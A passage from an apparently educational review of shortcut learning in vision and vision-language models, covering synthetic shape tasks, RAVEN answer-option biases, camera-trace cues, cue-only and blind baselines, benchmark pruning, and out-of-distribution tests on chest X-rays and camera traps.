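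With ordinary training, the networks stayed near chance on most kinds of shape, even when tested on the kinds they had trained on. This is not shortcut learning, because a shortcut would pass such an i.i.d. test. A six-layer network trained with meta-learning on exactly the same images was almost perfect. When Gupta and colleagues held out one kind of shape at a time, accuracy was about 95% or higher on all but arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes, and was lowest on bent lines.

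That makes it hard to blame the earlier failures on the convolutional design alone. But meta-learning normally lets a network practise on a few labelled examples before it answers. If the network also did this for the held-out shapes, it had help that Puebla and Bowers did not give their networks, which had to handle a new kind of shape in the first test without seeing any examples of it.

### Open and closed contours

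Funke and colleagues also investigated which cue a network might use. In their images, a main line of three to nine straight segments either closes into a loop or stays open. Several shorter distractors, each with one or two segments, surround it. People seem to decide whether a line closes by following it, which requires information from a large part of the image.

ResNet-50 scored 99.95% on new images from the same program, compared with 88.39% for people. Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 variations without further training. It still did well when the main line was curved or had more segments, but it was at or near chance when they changed the lines' width or colour. People scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black.

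To test how well a model could do the task using only local information, they trained BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 that processes the image only as patches of 33 × 33 pixels and adds up the evidence from them. No patch is big enough to show whether a long line closes, but BagNet-33 still reached almost 90%.

Maps of the evidence from each patch showed how the model distinguished open lines from closed ones. The distractors' segments were all at least 32 pixels long, but the main line could have shorter ones. A short segment with a loose end therefore had to be part of an open main line. If no patch contained such an end, the line was probably closed. The experimenters had not realised that making the distractors' segments long would reveal the answer.

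BagNet-33 is a form of cue-only baseline, since it gets local detail without the overall shape of the line. Its score shows that the cue could account for most of a good result, but not that ResNet-50 used it. To check, Funke and colleagues tested both networks on images whose distractors often had shorter segments, so that a loose end on a short segment no longer identified the main line. BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 did well, so ResNet-50 had evidently learned something else. Its failures with new line widths and colours suggest that this was not a general concept of closure either.

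### Matrix puzzles with revealing answers

In a matrix puzzle, the shortcut cue can be in the answer options. RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles released in 2019, follows the format of a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid with the last panel missing. The rows follow rules, such as the number of shapes increasing by one from panel to panel. The solver has to work out the rules and choose the missing panel from eight options.

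The program that made RAVEN created each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. In this invented set, each panel contains one shape:

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Square | Medium | Grey |
| B | Pentagon | Small | Grey |
| C | Pentagon | Medium | White |
| D | Circle | Medium | Grey |
| E | Pentagon | Medium | Grey |
| F | Pentagon | Large | Grey |
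| G | Triangle | Medium | Grey |
| H | Pentagon | Medium | Black |

Among the eight options, the most common shape is the pentagon (five options), the most common size is medium (six), and the most common shade is grey (six). Only option E has all three, and it is the right answer, so a solver can find it without any knowledge of the grid or its rules.

This works for almost any set made in this way. If *k* of the seven wrong options change a particular attribute, its right value appears 8 − *k* times. Each wrong value appears only once, because all the options are different. The right value is therefore the most common unless all seven wrong options change the same attribute.

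The right answer is the option that most resembles the others, so a network can learn to find it by comparing the options. Networks that saw only the eight options, without the grid, scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. New puzzles from the same program would not have exposed the problem, because their options had the same flaw.

A later version called I-RAVEN builds the options by repeated doubling. It starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed. It then copies both panels with a second attribute changed, and all four with a third. If the right answer is again a medium grey pentagon, and the changed values are square, large and black, the eight options are:

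| | Medium grey | Medium black | Large grey | Large black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon** | Right answer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Square** | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Every value now appears four times, so a vote ends in a tie on every attribute. Each option also has exactly three others that differ from it in one attribute, so no option is more central than the rest. The test is balanced in these respects, and networks that see only the options score close to chance. The doubling does not remove every possible cue. For example, if black appeared more often as a changed value than as a correct one across the dataset, a network could learn to avoid black.

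RAVEN-FAIR, another repaired version, also starts with the right answer, but it makes each new option by changing one attribute of any option already in the set, so the right answer is no longer always in the middle. A weak cue may remain, because options added early have more chances to be copied. If the program chooses among the existing options at random, it will copy the right answer about 2.6 times on average and the last option never. On average, the second option has as many options one change away from it as the right answer does, so picking the option with the most such neighbors could beat guessing but would often be wrong.

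### Left and right

A balanced test of a relation can also show what kind of training leads a network to learn it. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small transformers to match images with captions, as CLIP does. Each image was a row of ten pixels. An object was a single pixel whose number gave its category, and a typical caption was the equivalent of "3 is on the left of 8".

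The main setting had 20 object categories. The training images showed all 20 alone but only 15 in pairs, and the test images showed pairs of the remaining five. The network had to rank the right caption above every other caption in the training and validation sets. Both orders of each pair occurred equally often, so knowing which two objects were present did not help determine which was on the left.

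Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to a high level as the training pairs covered more categories. Showing each pair in more positions made little difference. Both changes add training images, so the number of images probably does not explain the benefit of more categories. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that variety in the labels makes the network more likely to learn a mechanism based on position that works for any object. With 15 categories there are 210 ordered pairs, and a single rule about position covers them all. Cooper and colleagues found a similar result for rotated objects, where networks did better on unfamiliar views of some objects when the training set showed more of the other objects from every direction.

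Yamamoto and colleagues traced how the rule works in a simplified, one-layer network. The network summarises an image by weighting each pixel. Part of that weight depends on position, and in some of the network's components it rises steadily from left to right, so the object on the right counts for more whatever its category. Other components give more weight to the left. When they removed the part of the calculation that combines object and position, accuracy on unseen pairs dropped to about 50%. The network could still identify the objects but not their order.

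The same mechanism appeared in images of 4 × 4 pixels, where accuracy on unseen pairs was 98%. But when each image had two correct captions, such as "3 is on the left of 8" and "8 is on the right of 3", the text network did not generalise with one layer and needed a second.

Flip augmentation would be harmful in this task, since reflecting the image reverses the answer.

### From synthetic images to photographs

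The contour images and RAVEN show that a model can get a high i.i.d. score on a synthetic task without using the intended feature. One such result refutes the claim that the task requires a certain ability. But synthetic tasks, like experiments with planted cues, can't show how common or strong shortcut cues are in photographs.

Rankings of networks may not hold for photographs either. When Sundaram and colleagues trained networks on photographs of symmetric and asymmetric scenes, the recurrent network lost its advantage. It scored 91% on new photographs, compared with 88% for the feed-forward network with spaced filters and 92% for a transformer with CLIP pretraining. None of the three generalised fully to the noise patterns. Natural symmetry is only approximate, because light falls from one side and backgrounds differ, so a method that compares pixels exactly is less useful.

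Moving to photographs also brought back uncontrolled cues and may have introduced overlap between training and test images, two problems the noise patterns didn't have. The symmetric photographs came from two collections made for research on symmetry, and the asymmetric ones from ImageNet, so a network could have learned to tell the collections apart by their typical subjects or picture quality. Sundaram and colleagues made 24 altered versions of each photograph, apparently before dividing the images into training and test sets. If so, almost every test image had another version of the same photograph in the training set, and the 91% result is weak evidence of how well the network would do on new photographs.

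In the reverse transfer, from noise patterns to natural images, all the networks trained on noise patterns failed on unaltered photographs. Transfer looked better on photographs whose right half was an exact reflection of the left, where the recurrent network scored 97%. But every image in that set was symmetric, so a network that tended to answer "symmetric" would also have scored well.

As an intermediate step, Tartaglini and colleagues used realistic computer-generated scenes of two objects on a table. The objects stood at different angles and under uneven light, so even identical ones did not match pixel for pixel. The transformers pretrained with CLIP scored between 80% and 90% without training on such scenes, which is good evidence that they were not just matching pixels. But the 16 objects differed in colour and texture as well as shape, so a network that mainly compared colours could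 also have done well. A test of shape would need objects with the same colour and texture.

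## Checking whether a benchmark can be passed without the intended feature

How high could a model score on the 16 table-top objects from the colours alone? This question is about the test itself, whichever network is being judged, and it applies to any *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items that many teams use to compare their models.

### Cue-only baselines

A *cue-only baseline* answers the question directly, because the model receives the cue without the intended feature. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

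1. Choose the part of the input that the model may use.
2. Strip everything else from every example, in training and test data alike.
3. Fit a new model to the stripped training examples.
4. Score it on the stripped test examples.

For the table-top scenes, the second step might replace each object with a plain disc of its average colour. The third step, training a new model on the disc images, matters because a network trained on whole scenes could fail on them just because it has never seen discs.

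A cue-only model's score needs to be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer. If 70% of the answers in a test are "same", a model can score 70% by always answering "same", so a score of 72% from colour alone would be little evidence that colour predicts the answers. A high score shows that the cue is enough to answer many of the items, but another model may solve them differently, as ResNet-50 did in Funke and colleagues' contour task.

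A low score is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code letter to each sentence so that the two letters together gave away the answer:

| Answer | First letter + second letter |
|---|---|
| Implies | A+B, C+D, E+F |
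| Contradicts | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neither | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Every letter appears once in each row, so a model that gets only one of the sentences can't use its letter to predict the answer. A model that gets both can answer perfectly without understanding either sentence. The same could happen with images and questions in a yes/no test. Suppose half the pictures have a blue border and half a red one, and half the questions begin "Is there" and half "Can you see". If the answer is "yes" exactly when blue goes with "Is there" or red with "Can you see", neither the border nor the wording predicts the answer by itself, but together they determine it.

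The original SNLI data also contained a cue of this kind. A language model scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with only the second. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the first sentence, the score rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the model had got wrong with the second sentence alone. Given "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", it correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other. In similar training examples, children near a camera were often smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. But the noun is part of the first sentence, so some of the gain may come from ordinary partial evidence.

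Whether a baseline fails also depends on how capable the baseline model is. SWAG, another language benchmark, uses wrong answers selected because a group of simpler models misclassified them as correct. A stronger model given the full input later solved the benchmark easily.

### Backgrounds, frequencies and camera traces

A photograph contains both the cue and the object, so testers have to edit the image to separate them. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this for backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as birds and wheeled vehicles, removed the objects and trained networks on what was left. The networks classified roughly 40 to 50% of the images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A blacked-out rectangle would still reveal an object's size and proportions, so in one version the researchers filled the gap with copies of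 the surrounding background.

These scores show that backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class, but a network given the whole picture might not need it. The same study found that ordinary networks did use backgrounds to some extent. Pasting objects onto backgrounds chosen to mislead caused errors on up to 87.5% of the images. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

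Other cues are spread across the whole image. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry the broad layout to fine ones that carry detail. A network takes a *frequency shortcut* if it recognises a class from a few of these waves. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found that such shortcuts could keep working on out-of-distribution test sets (*What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2023). For example, a zebra's stripes stand out in the frequency spectrum, and a test that changes the background or the drawing style may leave them intact. If it does, a good score on that test is no evidence against the shortcut.

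*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the slight traces that cameras and software leave in an image's pixels, which people can barely see. JPEG compression, for example, discards more or less fine detail depending on the quality setting. If pictures of one class tend to come from similar cameras or websites, these traces will predict the class.

Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between JPEG settings and image classes with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet collection of 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet. They also sorted the captions of about 40 million LAION images with camera records into 6,238 topics and found, for instance, that photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of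 plots of land.

To find out whether networks exploit such associations, they recompressed every ImageNet training image with one of 22 JPEG settings. They assigned a setting to each class at random. An image received its class's setting with probability *p*, and otherwise a random one. They then trained a ResNet-50 for each of several values of *p* and measured three things:

- how accurately a simple classifier could read the compression setting from the network's features, the numbers it computes to represent an image;
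- how accurately the features identified the class of an image;
- how far compression distracted the network.

The distraction score measures how much image compression affects classification accuracy. Each test image was classified by finding labelled images with similar features. In one run, the labelled images of the right class had the same compression as the test image, and those of the wrong classes had a different compression. In a second run, the images of the wrong classes had the matching compression. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two runs.

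As *p* rose, the features carried more information about compression and the distraction score increased. Accuracy on the original test images fell when the association was strong, but accuracy on test images recompressed like the training images rose. The networks that did worst on the original images would therefore have scored highest on an i.i.d. test. The features also carried more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although the experimenters had manipulated only compression.

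A cue-only baseline would have made this cue look almost harmless. With 22 settings for 1,000 classes, about 45 classes share each setting, so a model given only the setting would be right just 2.2% of the time, even at *p* = 100%. A network also given the image can use the setting to narrow the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45. This is the weakness of cue-only baselines that Feng and colleagues described, in a case where the cue is of some use alone but far more useful with the image.

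In the LAION experiment, Stojnić and colleagues varied the association between topic and camera settings by selecting images, without altering any pixels. They chose three sets of 6.4 million images, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained networks on each set with CLIP's method. The strongest association consistently led to the most distraction, and the weakest tended to lead to the least. Recognition was also best with the weakest association and worst with the strongest. How well the features revealed the camera settings followed no clear pattern.

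They tried two remedies on networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. One was to blur the training images, alter their colours or turn them grey. The other left the trained network alone and added a layer on top, which they trained to stop a classifier from reading the compression setting. For ResNet-50, the results were as follows:

| Version | JPEG setting read correctly | ImageNet accuracy | Distraction by JPEG (points) | Distraction by resizing (points) | Distraction by camera type (points) |
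|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

This test used six JPEG settings, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The added layer also reduced distraction from resizing and camera type, although it was trained only on compression. Together, the two remedies lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The original distraction scores were small. Even the unchanged network lost only 2.7 points between the most helpful and most harmful arrangements of compression settings, so compression probably explains little of its ordinary ImageNet score.

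Altering the training images also raised accuracy on three out-of-distribution sets: from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. It isn't clear that weaker camera traces were the reason, since a network trained on grey images is better prepared for sketches anyway. The added layer gives better evidence because it targeted only compression. It improved many networks on these sets, especially those most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

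Using computer-generated images does not automatically solve the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on identically compressed images from the generator Stable Diffusion, and it was still sensitive to compression (2.0 points) and resizing (6.1 points). They suggest that the generator reproduces traces of processing from the photographs it was trained on. The network may simply not have learned to ignore compression because compression never varied in its training images. When compression varied at random during training, the features contained almost no information about it.

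### What counts as unseen in web-scale data

Anyone who tests a network trained on LAION also has to decide which test images are new to it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed LAION images that resembled the test images until LAION was no closer to the test sets than ImageNet's training images were. By that standard, sketches were about as new to CLIP as to a network trained on ImageNet, and CLIP still did well. When the researchers later filtered out whole styles, the result was much less favourable to CLIP.

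The two results are compatible because they depend on different meanings of "unseen". A test image can count as unseen if the training data contains no copy of it, no very similar image, or no image in the same style. Each definition excludes different images and can lead to a different conclusion about the same network.

Both studies required access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain CLIP. Outsiders have neither for most commercial models, so they have to look for indirect signs that a model has already learned a benchmark. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini-3-Pro questions about medical and microscope images but withheld the images. Its accuracy went up when the instructions included the benchmark's name. They suggest that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns from public training sets and leaked test items. The name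 may also have helped simply by indicating the type of question.

### Questions answered without the image

Gemini-3-Pro is a *vision-language model*, which takes an image and a written question. Testers can easily separate the cue by leaving out the image and keeping the text. In the simplest version of this check, often called a blind test, they skip the training step and ask an existing model the questions.

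Accuracy without images varies widely. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects. It attributes these scores to questions whose wording or answer options leave only one plausible choice, and to questions that ask for facts a language model already knows. On KMMMU, a similar benchmark in Korean, Gemini-3-Flash scored 45.15% with images and 20.43% without, while GPT-5-Mini scored 21.32% and 9.75% (*KMMMU*, 2026). Both models kept a little under half of their accuracy, so the more accurate model lost about twice as many points.

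A test can reveal little about whether a model uses images if the images add little to its score. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how much images added in ten domains and found gains ranging from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. In the domain with the smallest gain, a model that ignored every image would lose only about one point.

A blind test can also miss cues that a model would have to learn from the benchmark itself. *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples from VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, and CV-Bench, which asks about the positions and distances of objects in images. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have an answer of three or less. When a question asks in what order objects appear and the right answer includes a clock, the clock is always fourth.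 In CV-Bench's questions about depth, "keyboard" is the right answer whenever it is an option.

Some of these patterns reflect facts about the world. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 centimetres tall, so a model can estimate a refrigerator's height from this range alone. Brown and colleagues count this as a shortcut in a test of visual measurement because it makes the image unnecessary, even though the knowledge is correct and useful.

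Their *Test-Set Stress-Test* looks for such patterns by training a model on the test questions and answers, without the images:

1. Split the test questions at random into *k* equal parts, usually five.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions and answers in all but one part.
3. Have it answer the questions in the remaining part, and record the probability it gives to each right answer. This is the question's bias score.
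4. Repeat until each part has been left out once.

Each question is scored by a model that did not train on it. The average accuracy estimates how well a model can do from the text alone, and the bias scores show which questions are easiest to answer without the image. This method examines the test's own questions, whereas tests such as VQA-CP change the common answers between training and testing to expose biases that a model learned in training.

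Brown and colleagues used a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows its text-only accuracy before and after training on the other parts of each benchmark. VideoMME, like VSI-Bench, contains questions about videos.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 |
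| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 |

A plain blind test would have ranked CV-Bench as only slightly easier to answer from text than MMMU, and VSI-Bench as the hardest of the four. The questions in both CV-Bench and VSI-Bench are built from templates, which probably makes their patterns easier to learn. Part of the gain from training comes from learning the most common answer. Always giving that answer scores 43.1% on CV-Bench and 34.0% on VSI-Bench, more than the language model scored on either benchmark before training. The rest of the gain, about 30 points on CV-Bench and 22 on VSI-Bench, must come from more specific patterns.

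These figures are lower bounds, since a stronger model might produce higher ones. *MMGist* reports 51.2% for MMMU without any training on the benchmark, compared with 43.5% in the table, although the two studies may have used different subsets of the questions.

For benchmarks built from templates, Brown and colleagues also offer a version of their test that shows which cue is responsible. It replaces the language model with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and uses features that the experimenters choose, such as which object a question names. The forest scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, slightly more than the language model, but only 43.5% on VSI-Bench. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, it scored 61.4% and relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers were the easiest, averaging 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of only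 3. Radiators had low bias scores, and their sizes varied far more, averaging 146 centimetres with a standard deviation of 110.

### Pruning a benchmark

Brown and colleagues also use the bias scores to repair a benchmark. They remove a small batch of the most biased questions, rerun the stress test on the rest, and repeat until the scores are low enough or they reach a limit on how many questions to remove.

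Designers repeat the test as they remove questions because removing too many can create a new shortcut. Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, and the answer is 2 for 50 of them, 3 for 20, 4 for 15 and 5 for 15. Always answering 2 scores 50%. If the designers removed all 50 questions whose answer is 2, always answering 3 would score 40%, and a model could also learn that the answer is never 2. If they instead remove ten of these questions at a time and check after each batch, they can stop after the third, when 2 and 3 are equally common and the best constant answer scores only 29%.

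Brown and colleagues applied the procedure to 3,056 VSI-Bench questions and removed 937 of them, or 30.7%. Counting questions lost the most (36.8%), and questions about the order of appearance lost the fewest (26.2%). They then tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, before and after training it on 10,000 new questions made from the same templates but about other rooms:

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, text only | Pruned, with video | Pruned, text only |
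|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| After the extra training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |

On the original questions, the extra training added 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, so a developer could easily have mistaken better guessing for better vision. On the pruned questions, it added 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without. After the extra training, the gap between the scores with and without video was 12.4 points on the original questions and 16.6 on the pruned ones. But the text still helped a good deal on the pruned questions, and before the extra training, pruning had hardly changed the gap.

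One objection to the stress test is that an honestly trained model never sees the test answers, so it could not learn patterns that exist only there. The LLaVA-Video-7B experiment partly answers this objection, because the model learned useful patterns from questions about different rooms. The random forest chose which questions to remove, and a different model measured the effect. If one model had done both, its text-only score would have fallen partly because the experimenters had removed the questions it got right.

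### MIRAGE

In the study known as MIRAGE, Asadi and colleagues first tested what models do when they receive no image. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to leading models of 2025 without an image. On average, the models described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an imagined picture a *mirage*. In one case, Gemini-3-Pro reported the number on a licence plate that did not exist.

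They then gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, once with the images or videos and once without. The *mirage score* is the accuracy without the images or videos divided by the accuracy with them. The average score was 70 to 80% for each model and 60 to 99% for each benchmark, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

The formula doesn't correct for guessing, which inflates the score. If a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly with images and guesses at random without them, its mirage score is 62.5%, even though the text didn't help it. Subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both accuracies before dividing removes this effect. The table applies this correction to MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, using the study's counts of correct answers.

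| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Mirage score after subtracting 20% for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The corrected scores are lower but still substantial, and they differ a lot between models. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them, perhaps partly because it noticed the missing images more often and declined to answer, which would count as an error.

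The counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images, and adding them raised its score by 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The figures may come from separate runs, but the claim is too strong as it stands.

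Asadi and colleagues built a cue-only baseline by training a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. They left out the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions.

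This is strong evidence that many of ReXVQA's questions can be answered from their text alone. It is weaker evidence about the losing models and the radiologists, because the models may not have practiced on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists certainly hadn't. Training a second model on the same questions with the images included would be a fairer way to measure what the X-rays contribute.

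The wording of the instructions also affects the result of a blind test. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the instructions didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and equal in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes, but it may just put less effort into a question when told to guess. Either way, a tester who asks for guesses will probably underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

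MMMU-Pro is a filtered version of MMMU; its designers removed questions that text-only models could answer. The three models in Asadi and colleagues' cleaning experiment still answered between 44.6% and 49.6% of its questions correctly without images. Like SWAG, MMMU-Pro had been checked against weaker models than the ones later tested on it.

Asadi and colleagues propose *B-Clean*, a method for cleaning benchmarks. They give each model every question without the image, remove any question that at least one model gets right, and compare the models on the rest. With three models, this removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

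Much of that could be luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Removing every question that some model gets right would discard about half of even a flawless benchmark, and adding more models would discard more. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that at least one of five models could answer 46.1% of the questions without the image, and much of that could also be luck.

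B-Clean also changes what the benchmark measures. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, which makes the benchmark a reversed test with no agreeing items. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because the model gives its text-only answer when it cannot make out the image, and that answer is wrong on every remaining question. The low score is therefore not an estimate of how well the model sees. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute and recommend using them only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

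Even comparisons between models on the cleaned benchmarks are uncertain. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed places on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text had distorted the original rankings. But the two models were then only 1.1 points apart on the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions and 2.0 points apart on the 514 from MedXpertQA-MM. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could easily have produced either order.

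The critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study damning. In a more technical response, *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that the study combined two different failures. In one, a model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds an internal representation of a picture that is not there and answers from that. They argue that better questions could prevent the first failure but not the second.

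Ben-Levi and colleagues tested two open models. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. They labelled it as genuine if the model responded, without the image, that it could not answer. They then used classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image was present. When they compared matched pairs of answers to rephrased versions of one question, the best classifiers were right 96 to 97% of the time on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, and 71 to 76% of the time on MedXpertQA. They interpret the difference as a sign of two mechanisms, because VQA-RAD's questions contain few textual clues.

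An answer could be labeled a mirage even if the model used the image. The model might infer an answer from the text and then confirm it using the image, so it would give the same answer with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy, and they present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

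## Tests at other hospitals and other places

A cue-only baseline can measure only a cue that someone has thought of. Testing a model on images from a new place, such as another hospital or forest, may expose a cue that nobody suspected, because many properties of the images change at once. The drawback is that the intended feature may change too.

### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and camera traps

Zech and colleagues, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), trained networks on X-rays from some hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from others. The networks did well on held-out images from the training hospitals but did not consistently do as well on outside images, as Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) recount in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*. The hospital itself was the cue, since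 pneumonia was much more common in the images from one hospital system than in those from another, and Zech and colleagues showed that a network could tell from an X-ray which system it came from.

An invented example shows how much such a cue can be worth. Hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 400 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, of which 20 have it. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every image from A a higher score than every image from B. About 95% of the pneumonia images come from A, compared with 38% of the others. If ties count as half, the model's AUC, the measure that Puebla and Bowers used for same-different judgements, is

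½ + ½ × (0.95 − 0.38) ≈ 0.79.

At a third hospital, every image has the same source, so the same rule scores 0.5.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). In one widely used collection, almost all the COVID-19 X-rays came from a single source, while the negative ones came from other hospitals and periods. They trained networks on two collections with this fault, and the networks did extremely well on held-out images from their own collection but far worse on outside images. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the answer, pointed to the letters that label the patient's left or right side and to the position of the shoulders. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, add annotations and patterns at the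 image border to these cues, and repeat DeGrave and colleagues' warning that a network may switch to another cue when it loses one.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied pictures from camera traps, which photograph animals automatically as they pass. A camera trap stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, and a random split puts that background in both the training and test sets. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, its background predicts "coyote". The networks did much worse on pictures from new locations than on new pictures from locations in the training set. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) cite the study for a related example, a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach.

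Comparing locations does not isolate the background as a cue. A new location may also have different species, or vegetation that hides more of the animal. Even a network that never linked a background to a species might be worse at detecting an animal in unfamiliar surroundings.

### COVID-19 models on three outside datasets

According to Haynes and colleagues, a review by Roberts and colleagues found that 29 of 37 papers on early COVID-19 models reported no test on outside images. The review also found that 16 publications had used children's X-rays as the images without COVID-19. A network could do well on such a collection by telling children from adults.

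Haynes and colleagues retested two well-known COVID-19 models, DarkCovidNet and Deep-COVID, along with a simple four-layer network and three versions of a standard design, DenseNet-121. The three versions differed in their pretraining. The first was trained on ImageNet photographs. The second was trained on ImageNet and then on about 4,400 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The third came from a group led by Wehbe, which had trained it on general chest X-rays and then on a private collection with more than 3,000 COVID-19 images.

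All six networks then trained on part of one collection, which combines 184 COVID-19 images from websites and publications with 5,000 images from CheXpert, a set of X-rays from Stanford Hospital. An image's source therefore predicts perfectly whether it shows COVID-19. Its size also helps predict this, since the Stanford images are at most 500 pixels across and the COVID-19 images are up to 3,500.

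The three outside datasets differ in how well they remove this cue:

- Dataset I contains 152 newer COVID-19 images from the same web collection and 304 other images from a Brazilian hospital, so source still predicts the answer.
- Dataset II contains 1,752 COVID-19 images and 671 others from hospitals in several countries.
- Dataset III contains 426 of each from one hospital in Granada, all from the same period.

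Dataset III is the best test of whether the networks detect the disease itself, because neither the hospital nor the date can reveal the answer. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three training runs. For the last two columns, Haynes and colleagues covered part of each image in the networks' own held-out test with a black box.

| Network | Own test | Dataset I | Dataset II | Dataset III | Own test, random area hidden | Own test, lungs hidden |
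|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.609 | 0.982 | 0.910 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet, chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet, Wehbe | 0.881 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| Four-layer network | 0.840 | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.781 | 0.761 |

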